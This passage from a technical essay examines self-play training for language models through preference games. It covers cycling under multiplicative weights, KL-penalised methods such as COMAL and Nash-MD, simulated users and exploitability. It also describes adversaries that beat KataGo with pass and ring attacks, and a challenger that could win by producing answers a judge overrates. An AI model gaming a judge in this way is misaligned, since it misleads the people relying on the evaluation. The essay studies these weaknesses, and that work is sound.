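Even with a perfect judge, self-play can miss the equilibrium of the preference game. The regret argument applies to the average of all policies produced during training, but developers normally release only the last one. The proofs also assume exact updates to a table of probabilities, whereas training adjusts billions of network weights using sampled comparisons.

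### The last policy keeps cycling

In this example, two players play rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both start by playing rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. The low-regret update, also called multiplicative weights, multiplies each move's probability by exp(η × its payoff against the current policy) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Against the starting policy, rock has an expected payoff of 0, paper 0.25 and scissors −0.25, so with a step size η of 1, the update multiplies their probabilities by 1, 1.28 and 0.78. The results add up to 1.016, and dividing by that total gives the second row of the table.

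| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Paper overtakes rock, scissors overtakes paper, and after 14 rounds rock leads again, by a larger margin than at the start. But the average of the first 14 policies is 33% rock, 29% paper and 38% scissors, and the best opponent earns only 0.09 against it.

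Every policy in this run beats the one before it, but the policy after round 14 only ties with the starting policy and loses to the round 4 policy by 0.34 points per game. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see steady progress.

The policy moves outwards because each round shrinks the product of the three probabilities, which is largest at equilibrium, where each move has probability 1/3. Before rescaling, the update leaves this product unchanged, because the payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any policy add up to zero. But unless the policy is already at equilibrium, the new weights add up to more than 1, so rescaling makes the product smaller. A smaller step size slows this drift but doesn't stop it.

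With infinitely small steps, the product stays constant and the policy circles the equilibrium at a fixed distance. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that a family of low-regret rules behaves like this in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every move. From almost any starting point, the policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that a version of the rule with random sampling also fails to converge to the equilibrium, and spends most of its time near policies that always play one move.

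Mertikopoulos and colleagues show, however, that these rules can settle down if the game's only equilibrium always plays a single move. In a preference game, that move is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. In the earlier example where 51% of people prefer A to B, A's win rate is 0.01 higher than B's against any policy, so each round multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.01η). The last policy therefore converges to A, but slowly. With a step size of 1, going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 460 rounds.

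### Why developers don't release the average

A developer could play the average by keeping the model from every round and picking one at random for each prompt. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the models from 42 rounds would take up nearly six terabytes, and all of them would have to be ready to answer. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) write in *COMAL* that they know of nobody who has done this.

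Storage is a smaller obstacle if each round trains only a small add-on to a shared network, as in some of the experiments below. But after three rounds, a third of the answers would still come from the first model, which is usually the weakest. Under the theorem, early mistakes fade from the average over many rounds, but language models are rarely trained for that many.

Averaging the networks' weights produces a single model, but this model differs from the mixture in the theorem because a network's output isn't linear in its weights. Munos and colleagues tried weight averaging on a summarisation task, using a running average that favours recent weights. The averaged model won 48% of comparisons against the last model in one setting and 66% in another.

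### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty can stop the cycling. In online mirror descent, the standard method mentioned earlier, the update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ) × exp(η × payoff of y against π_t)

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the reference policy μ plays each move a third of the time, with η = 1 and τ = 0.5. The first two factors then halve the differences between the log-probabilities before the payoffs widen those differences again. From the same starting policy as before, each move's probability is within about one percentage point of 1/3 after ten rounds.

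The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.1 and a step size of η = 1, a policy near the equilibrium still moves away from it. At the same τ, it moves toward the equilibrium only if η is below about 0.58.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version for preference games. If the step size η is at most τ/(τ² + 0.5), each round multiplies the KL divergence between the penalised game's equilibrium and the current policy by at most 1 − ητ/2. For τ = 0.1 and the largest allowed step, the divergence halves at least every 70 rounds or so. The guaranteed convergence is much slower for Nash-MD, which plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies. Munos and colleagues bound the divergence by 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds, and for τ = 0.1 this bound falls below 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds. Both results are upper bounds on the divergence,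 so actual convergence may be faster.

The cost is that the policy converges to the equilibrium of a different game. If π_τ is the equilibrium with the penalty, the original win rate against a rival π′ satisfies

P(π_τ beats π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ(KL(π′, μ) − KL(π_τ, μ))

A rival can win more than half of its comparisons against the penalised equilibrium π_τ only if it moves further from the reference policy than π_τ does. In the earlier example with three groups of people and τ = 0.1, a rival that always gives the first answer wins 51.8% of comparisons against π_τ.

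The effect can be much larger when the reference policy is lopsided. If the reference policy in the 51–49 example gives A 10% of the time, the original equilibrium still always gives A, but the penalised equilibrium with τ = 0.1 gives it only 10.9% of the time. For long answers, the bound can also become uninformative. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.6 under the reference policy, has a total probability of about exp(−100), so a rival that always gives this answer has a KL divergence of about 100 from the reference policy. Multiplying by τ = 0.1 gives about 10, while a win rate is at most 1.

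The penalty may still be worthwhile because it also keeps the policy near answers that the judge can assess. But it replaces the guarantee that no rival wins more than half the time with a guarantee about rivals near the reference policy.

### Moving the reference policy

COMAL keeps the stability of the penalty and still aims for the original equilibrium. It solves the game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. If π_t is the current reference policy, the next one satisfies

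π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(P(y beats π_{t+1})/τ)

Let π* be an equilibrium of the original game. Taking logarithms and averaging once over answers from π* and once over answers from π_{t+1} gives two equations. Subtracting one from the other leaves

KL(π*, π_t) − KL(π*, π_{t+1}) = KL(π_{t+1}, π_t) + (P(π* beats π_{t+1}) − 1/2)/τ

The last term can't be negative, because π* wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy. So each stage reduces the divergence from π* by at least the divergence between the old and new reference policies. Multiplicative weights doesn't guarantee this because it uses win rates against the old policy, which are out of date once the policy changes.

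Liu and colleagues tested convergence on three answers with circular preferences, where each answer was preferred to the next with probability 90%, 90% and 80%. Repeated DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. SPPO and repeated IPO also cycled, while a method with a fixed KL penalty converged to a policy other than the equilibrium. Of these methods, only COMAL reached the equilibrium.

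Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium policy uses every answer the starting model could give. A language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so this policy would sometimes have to answer with random gibberish. Any answer an equilibrium policy gives must win exactly half of its comparisons against that policy, so the assumption holds only if the judge picks gibberish over the policy's answers half the time. The calculation above only requires that the starting model can give every answer that π* gives, so a proof without this assumption may be possible.

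*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reach the original game's equilibrium without solving a series of games. Its method, optimistic multiplicative weights, predicts the next win rates by extrapolating from the last two rounds. After an initial phase, the latest policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor each round. But this proof also assumes an equilibrium that gives every answer a positive probability.

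### Five methods compared

The table below adds three methods to Nash-MD and COMAL. INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), samples pairs of answers from the current model, has the judge compare them, and fits the mirror descent update by regression. MPO, from *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024), adapts magnetic mirror descent, a method from game research that penalizes moving away from a fixed "magnet" policy and from the previous policy. Its update is equivalent to online mirror descent with a smaller step, η/(1 + ητ), so the rate that Liu and colleagues prove applies to both INPO and MPO when every step is exact. Nash Prox comes from *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025).

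| Method | What the last policy approaches | Proved rate | Policies in the proof | Preferences in the proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash-MD | Equilibrium with the KL penalty | Divergence at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds | Tabular | Exact |
| INPO | Equilibrium with the KL penalty | Divergence falls by a constant factor per round | Tabular | Exact |
| MPO, with a fixed magnet | Equilibrium with the KL penalty | Same as INPO | Tabular | Exact |
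| COMAL | Original equilibrium | No overall rate | Tabular | Exact |
| Nash Prox, theoretical version | Equilibrium with the KL penalty | For an error of ε, about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons (1/ε and 1/ε² for a single prompt) | Parametrised | Sampled |

A tabular policy stores a separate probability for each answer, so an update can change one without affecting unrelated answers. A parametrised policy, such as a language model, computes its probabilities from shared weights. Only the proof for Nash Prox covers both parametrised policies and sampled comparisons. Its rates include a 1/ε⁴ term, which is 100 million for an error of 0.01, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

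Tiapkin and colleagues first study plain self-play with gradient steps. The model's opponent changes whenever the model does, so the best response changes too. Their proof limits this movement by requiring a strong enough KL penalty and increasingly large batches of comparisons. Nash Prox also penalizes the model for moving away from a recent version of itself, so the KL penalty no longer has to meet a minimum strength.

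The proof also requires that small changes in the weights have small effects and that the gradient vanishes only where the policy is close to equilibrium. Tables of probabilities and some special parametrisations meet these conditions, but nobody has shown that the transformers used in most language models do. As a shortcut, the practical version of Nash Prox also keeps the recent version as a running average of the current model's weights, instead of solving one game before moving to the next.

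### Realisability, boundedness and concentrability

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) has its own theorem about learning each update from samples. According to Tsai and colleagues, who re-implemented DNO's practical version, the theorem bounds the distance between the learned policy and the exact update if three conditions hold.

Realisability means that some setting of the network's weights produces the policy each update specifies. The exact update might raise one answer's probability and leave a paraphrase's unchanged, but there may be no weights that raise the first without changing the second. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes realisability in a similar proof and acknowledges that it may fail in practice.

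The boundedness assumption puts a ceiling on the rewards implied by the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old one's. Li and colleagues analyzed a form of self-play that has no judge and always treats human-written or other expert answers as the winners. Their bound on the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the ceiling, so doubling the ceiling multiplies the bound by 16. In SPIN, one method of this kind, the size of the gradient fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001 during training. A version with bounded rewards was much steadier.

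Concentrability compares how often a policy gives an answer with how often that answer appears in the training data. If the updated policy should give an answer half the time but the data contain it once in 10,000 samples, the ratio is 5,000. The average error on the data could then be small even if the error in the policy is large. A related problem is that standard methods can need exponentially more data as the KL penalty weakens. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this by making the model explore deliberately.

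Even the step size can be far outside what the theory allows. In their language model experiment, Liu and colleagues started with a step size of η = 500 and ητ = 1/3, so τ was about 0.0007. Taken literally, their theorem on the penalised game allows a step size of at most 0.0013 for that τ. If one answer's win rate were one percentage point higher than another's, an exact update with η = 500 would multiply the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 148. A few passes of gradient descent with a low learning rate probably don't come close to making that update, which may be why training remains stable.

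### A re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 and published the study in 2026. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, for three rounds on about 64,000 prompts in total. The model being trained wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o, the "teacher", added a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings.

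Performance rose in every round. The win rates below are against GPT-4o's answers on AlpacaEval, with a statistical adjustment for length:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Average length before training | 2,237 characters | 1,375 characters |
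| Average length after round 3 | 3,786 characters | 7,506 characters |

Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. The adjustment may not work for answers this long, and nobody tested whether it does. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so some of the gain may come from answers that resemble GPT-4o's.

When a larger open model from the same family did the rating instead, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. GPT-4o still judged the results, so this only partly addresses the concern.

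In a separate set of runs on Llama, removing the teacher's answers lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, erasing more than half of the gain over the untrained model. The unadjusted win rate fell only from 41.8% to 40.9%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from learning from a stronger model, whereas AlphaZero had no such teacher.

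Tsai and colleagues list several departures from the theory:

1. The equilibrium guarantee covers an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, which they never evaluated. They tested individual models.
2. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the theoretical training target is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73. DPO uses a target of 1. Rescaling the win rates could close this gap, but the theorem would then require more data.
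3. A gap of two points on GPT-4o's rating scale stands in for a large difference in win rate, and the study did not measure how well the two correspond.
4. GPT-4o sometimes gave too few ratings or numbered them inconsistently. It also always saw its own answer last, so any preference for a position would affect that answer systematically.
5. The model wrote its answers once at the start of each round. They became less representative as it changed, and five answers cover little of what it could write.

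The study therefore supports DNO as a training method, at least for small models and as judged by GPT-4o, but it doesn't test whether DNO finds an equilibrium. The theory predicts that an exact update beats the previous policy, but this was also true in the rock-paper-scissors run.

### Do the missing proofs matter?

Research on games suggests that a convergence proof for the exact algorithm is a poor guide to which neural version will work best. In five games with hidden information, Rudolph and colleagues compared four algorithms designed for finding equilibria with three general-purpose policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of moves that earned more than expected. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game, using three random starting points, then ran the best five settings from ten new starting points, for 7,000 runs in all. None of the specialised algorithms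 outperformed the general-purpose methods, and most did clearly worse. In Liar's Dice, PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, beat specialised algorithms by 0.09 to 0.49 points per game in the three reported match-ups.

Theory still helped produce that result. The successful methods used a stronger bonus for randomness than is usual in single-player problems, and this bonus acts much like a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have dismissed PPO because they didn't tune it this way. They also note that four of the five games are rather similar, and that other versions of the specialised algorithms, or longer training, might do better.

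Results with language models are just as mixed. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with three methods and had a larger Gemma model judge the answers. Nash Prox won 56% of comparisons against online IPO and 53% against online DPO. But online DPO beat online IPO 53% to 47%, even though online IPO has a convergence proof under suitable conditions and online DPO isn't designed to find the equilibrium. The team left out Nash-MD because they estimated each configuration would take about 1,000 hours of GPU time.

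Liu and colleagues ran the longest of these tests, training Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 rounds. The repeated version of IPO, which has no fixed penalty, improved quickly, then fell behind as its answers grew longer. INPO started to decline after 30 rounds, while COMAL kept improving until about round 36. COMAL's best model beat the best model from every other method, although its 51.3% win rate against one version of INPO is within the margin of error for about 800 prompts. The judge was the same model that had guided training.

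These results show that the way a method controls its updates affects long runs. In the reported comparisons, the best models from the different methods form a simple ranking, with no rock-paper-scissors cycle. This fits the earlier finding that averaging verdicts over prompts removes cycles, though individual prompts could still have them.

The lack of a convergence proof is therefore a minor concern for a developer who wants a better model after three rounds. Three small steps give the policy little time to cycle, and where a prompt has a Condorcet winner, the last policy can converge anyway. Answers that get longer each round and an unreliable judge are more immediate problems. The developer can save earlier models and compare the newest against all of them, which would have exposed the problem in the rock-paper-scissors run.

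The proof matters much more if the developer claims that no rival can beat the model more than half the time. Rudolph and colleagues could check such a claim without a proof, because their games were small enough to compute the best response exactly. Nobody can do that for a language model. Training a rival against the finished model can show that the model is exploitable, but not that it isn't. If the rival wins 60% of comparisons, exploitability is at least 0.1, but if it wins only half, a better-trained rival might still win more.

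## What changes when the rules and moves cannot be written down?

AlphaZero could work out exactly which position would follow each legal move, and there were few enough moves for its network to give each one a probability. A language model writing a single answer also has exact rules, because choosing a token adds it to the text. But in a conversation, what happens next depends on the user, and nobody has an exact simulator of users. The number of moves is a separate problem that arises even for a single answer.

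### The user's next message

A self-play program can learn the rules of a game as it plays. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. MuZero turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a network predicts how each candidate move would change it. The program then searches these predicted states much as AlphaZero searches real positions. MuZero also plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

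But MuZero's training games were played under the real rules, so it received the exact position after every move played and the exact result at the end. If its learned model was wrong, another game could expose the mistake, and more games were easy to run. The equivalent for conversation would be an unlimited supply of real users willing to respond to anything the language model tried. Logs of past conversations are a poor substitute because they record how a user responded to one answer, not how the same user would have responded to a different one.

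Developers therefore often have another language model play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such simulated users with people on τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, then ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

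Most simulators made the job too easy. When GPT-4o played a customer, about 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give every detail at the start. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt to make one simulator act more like a person, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

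The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated user, and the agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied between 67.0% and 75.9%. They then had people take the simulated user's place on some of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Selection could explain part of the first gap, since an agent that fails a task five times may still succeed on the sixth try, but it doesn't explain the second. Each group had only three tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. The simulator also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular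 English than for speakers of Standard American English.

Conversations also lack the exact results that MuZero had. τ-bench scores the agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. In Zhou and colleagues' study, users judged 70.6% of the official failures to be successes, and a third of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes. Some users may have missed an error in the database, but the check and the users were clearly measuring different things.

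Both studies used simulators for testing, but training on a simulator could do more harm. Suppose an agent can either act at once, which works only if the customer's first message contains every detail, or ask a question first, which works 75% of the time. If simulated customers give every detail 90% of the time and real ones only 40%, an agent trained on the simulator learns never to ask, and it succeeds with 40% of real customers instead of 75%.

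### The number of possible answers

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible answers of 100 tokens. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Most of the answers are gibberish, but even two sensible choices for each token would leave about 10³⁰.

In the regret argument, a player compares its choice with every alternative. The training methods for language models compare a handful of sampled answers, often five per prompt. If the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, the chance that n samples include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

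| How often the model gives the answer | Chance that five samples include it | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 10 | 41% | 29 |
| 1 time in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 time in 2,000 | 0.25% | about 6,000 |

The strongest reply to a model may be an answer that the model itself almost never gives, so sampling from the model is a poor way to look for it.

A model that adds a summary to one answer in 2,000 will do so many times across 60,000 training prompts, and it can carry the habit over to other prompts. It can't do this with a correct argument that applies to only one question. Self-play on a few samples should therefore find general habits of style more easily than better answers to particular questions. This may be one reason answers grew longer in several of the experiments described earlier.

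### Data on good play are not enough

Suppose a learner has a fixed set of data and can't try anything new. If it has no opponent, the data need to cover only the best policy, because a cautious learner can assume the worst about everything else. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that a game requires more. In their example, the row player wants the number in the table to be large, the column player wants it to be small, and the data contain nothing about one of the four cells:

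| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | ? | 0.75 |

If the missing number is 0, the equilibrium is row 1 and column 1. Switching would reduce the row player's payoff from 0.25 to 0, and would make the column player concede 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the missing number is 1, the same check gives row 2 and column 2. The data include equilibrium play in both cases, but no amount of data on the three known cells can show which case is real. The row player's safest choice is to play each row half the time, which guarantees 0.125 less than the value of the game in either case.

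In the missing cell, one player follows the equilibrium and the other deviates. Cui and Du prove that learning an equilibrium requires data covering every such deviation by either player, and that this coverage is sufficient. The data don't need to cover combinations in which both players deviate.

If the equilibrium of a preference game always gives answer A, the data need to include comparisons of A with every other answer, but not comparisons among the others. For 1,000 possible answers, this means 999 comparisons instead of the 499,500 needed to cover every pair, but for 10⁴⁷⁰ answers, even the smaller set would be impossible to collect.

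Cui and Du's proof treats each combination of moves separately, whereas a judge can generalise from the answers in its training data to similar ones. Its results for comparisons missing from that data are extrapolated and may be wrong. Using the judge to evaluate fresh answers during training doesn't solve this, because the judge learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Answer E, the rare bad answer that the judge overrated in an earlier example, was a one-sided deviation that the data barely covered. The theorem for Direct Nash Optimization includes a related coverage requirement, the concentrability condition.

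### Measuring exploitability with a challenger

For a single prompt, the best response to a policy π in the preference game can always be one fixed answer, so the exploitability of π is

max over y of P(y beats π) − 1/2

The win rate of any given answer y is easy to estimate by sampling a hundred answers from π and having the judge compare each with y. Finding the answer with the highest win rate is hard, because a better y could be anywhere among the 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities.

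Training a challenger against the frozen model gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and how close that bound is to the true value depends on the challenger. *GARIP* (2026) applies this test to programs for four board games, including Connect Four and Othello, giving each challenger 400 training updates. In one game, the challengers won 25% of the time against the program from ordinary self-play. A copy of that program would have won about half the time, so these challengers were far from the best response. The test can still rank programs by how hard they are to exploit with a given amount of training.

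### Attacks on KataGo

The clearest evidence of what a challenger can find comes from Go, where the rules and results are exact and a player has at most a few hundred moves to choose from. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of it. Each adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network during search to predict KataGo's replies.

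Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

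The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary play, two stones are a large advantage. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and that few had expected him to win.

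Self-play probably missed this weakness because both players had it. If KataGo's network rates a threatened ring as safe, a copy with the same network does too, so it doesn't try to capture the ring and the game never shows that the rating was wrong. Losing corrects a network's mistakes only if the opponent can exploit them. KataGo's current training run has produced more than 106 million games, but even that many games provide little information about positions that neither side plays towards.

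Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own: from December 2022, its developers started a small share of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each time, they or Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the result:

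| Defence | Type of attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
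| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring (another adversary) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the capture.

Training against a particular attack usually stopped that attack. After KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the original adversary's win rate fell to almost nothing. But a new adversary could win with a slightly different ring, even though the difference hardly matters to a human player. The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

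Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, since a different kind of network had it too. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, give evidence that self-play isn't the only cause. They trained a convolutional network on a million human games, with no self-play, and the original ring adversary still won 70% of games that began from ring positions. A network that combined convolutional and transformer layers lost only 24% of these games, but nobody trained a new adversary against it. Threatened rings of this kind are probably rare in human games too, so the shared cause may be a lack of examples.

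KataGo's developers began moving its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. There seems to be no published attack on the new networks yet, but Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that the change alone won't remove the weakness.

Go should be an easier case than language, because its rules and results are exact and the program is far better than any human. If self-play leaves a gap this large in Go, a language model's high average win rate is weak evidence that no rival could beat it. The practical harm may be smaller for language models, though, because users, unlike KataGo's opponents, usually aren't trying to beat the model.

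### Leagues and response oracles

Game researchers have tried to close such gaps by training against a varied population of opponents instead of one copy of the agent. One method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing list of policies and plays them against each other to fill in a payoff table. It then finds the equilibrium of that table, trains a best response to it and adds the response to the list.

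In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the list of policies starts with always-rock. The best response is always-paper, which joins the list. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always-paper, so always-scissors joins next. With all three available, the equilibrium plays each one third of the time. No response can beat that, so the method stops. In a large game, the best response comes from a training run, so the method may stop just because that run failed to find a winning reply.

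DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019, used a similar approach, training its players in a group called a league. The main players trained against past and present members of the league, including exploiters, which were trained to find weaknesses in the other players. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, which gave it strategies that self-play might not have found.

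*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) offers an explanation of why training against a population of opponents helps. It represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and the width at each height is the number of strategies of similar skill that beat each other in a cycle. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play nearly perfectly or as badly as possible. In the wide middle, a program that trains against one opponent can cycle through strategies without getting better, while a population that covers the whole cycle forces it to improve.

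Wang and colleagues point out that their attack is hard to fit into this picture. KataGo should be near the narrow top, yet it loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Perhaps KataGo is much further from perfect play than its record against people suggests.

Training against a population of opponents reduces exploitability but does not eliminate it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training methods in a fighting game. Policies from league training and PSRO were generally harder to exploit than one from single-player training, but a trained challenger eventually beat every policy more than half the time. Human players could also beat the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. Tseng and colleagues propose PSRO as a defence for Go but did not test it. It may require too much computing, since finding attacks in their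 nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

For language models, the closest experiments are on red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained a series of attacking models over several rounds against a small defender. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) does the reverse, using a language model as the oracle to write game strategies as code. None of the preference-game algorithms described so far trains a separate exploiter.

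A developer could add one by freezing the model, training a challenger to win the judge's comparisons, and then including it among the model's opponents. But the challenger might win by finding answers like E, which the judge overrates. In Go, an adversary's win counts however odd its moves, but in a preference game people would have to check whether the challenger's answers were better or the judge had only overrated them.

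### Staying where the data are

The KL penalty helps with part of this problem because it reduces the number of answers that matter. As described earlier, a best response to any opponent gives no answer more than exp(1/τ) times as often as the reference policy does. If the training pairs come from the reference policy, they therefore cover, in principle, every one-sided deviation that could benefit a player. The number of comparisons needed may still be very large, because a pair made up of one equilibrium answer and one rival answer can be up to exp(2/τ) times as common in play as in the data. This factor is about 7 for τ = 1, but nearly 500 million for τ = 0.1.

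The penalty also makes the search for rivals easier. A policy that always does something the reference policy does once in N answers, and otherwise matches it, has a KL divergence of log N. If the model is still close to the reference policy, a rival that raises the win rate from 50% to 100% gains 0.5, so at τ = 0.1 the penalty exceeds the gain when the divergence is above 5. A divergence of 5 means always doing something the reference policy does about once in 150 answers. A few hundred samples per prompt would probably find it, but five probably would not. At τ = 0.01, the limit is 50, or about once in 5 × 10²¹ answers, and sampling is useless again.

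A strong enough penalty can therefore make both coverage and search manageable for single answers, but it also limits what the model can learn. At τ = 1, training can increase the probability of an answer that wins every comparison, relative to one that loses every comparison, by at most a factor of 2.7.

The penalty also applies only to the model, not to the user. Developers measure it on training prompts, but a user can send something different or lead a conversation somewhere not covered by the data used to train the reference policy or the judge. Restricting KataGo to ordinary-looking moves would not have stopped the ring attack, because the adversary could still play strange ones.

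## Do strategies learned in self-play work with people?

KataGo's opponents want it to lose, but most people who use a language model want it to succeed. When players share an interest, as in the driving game, equilibria may not be interchangeable. A program that trains with copies of itself may therefore learn one equilibrium and fail with a partner who has learned another.

A partner's mistakes also do more damage than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples of a program that plans as if the person it plays with will play perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the program expects 3 points and gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it chooses an option that is worth 8 points only if the person makes the matching move. The person makes a different move, and the program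 gets 1 point, the worst result in the game.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game for two strangers to illustrate the problem. Each picks one of ten levers without communicating. If they pick the same lever, they score 1 point, or 0.9 if it is one particular lever. If they pick different levers, they score nothing.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1 point, since the policy's partner is a copy that always makes the same choice. A second training run also settles on one of those nine but matches the first run's lever only one time in nine, so two separately trained policies average 0.11 points. The lever that pays 0.9 would be a much better choice with a stranger, because it is the only one that stands out.

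Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds that lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the moves that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged, and trains a policy π with randomly relabelled copies of itself:

max over π of (average over φ of J(π, φ(π)))

J is the team's average payoff and φ is a random relabelling. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a policy that picks one of them earns 1/9 on average in training, while picking the 0.9 lever still earns 0.9.

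### Hanabi

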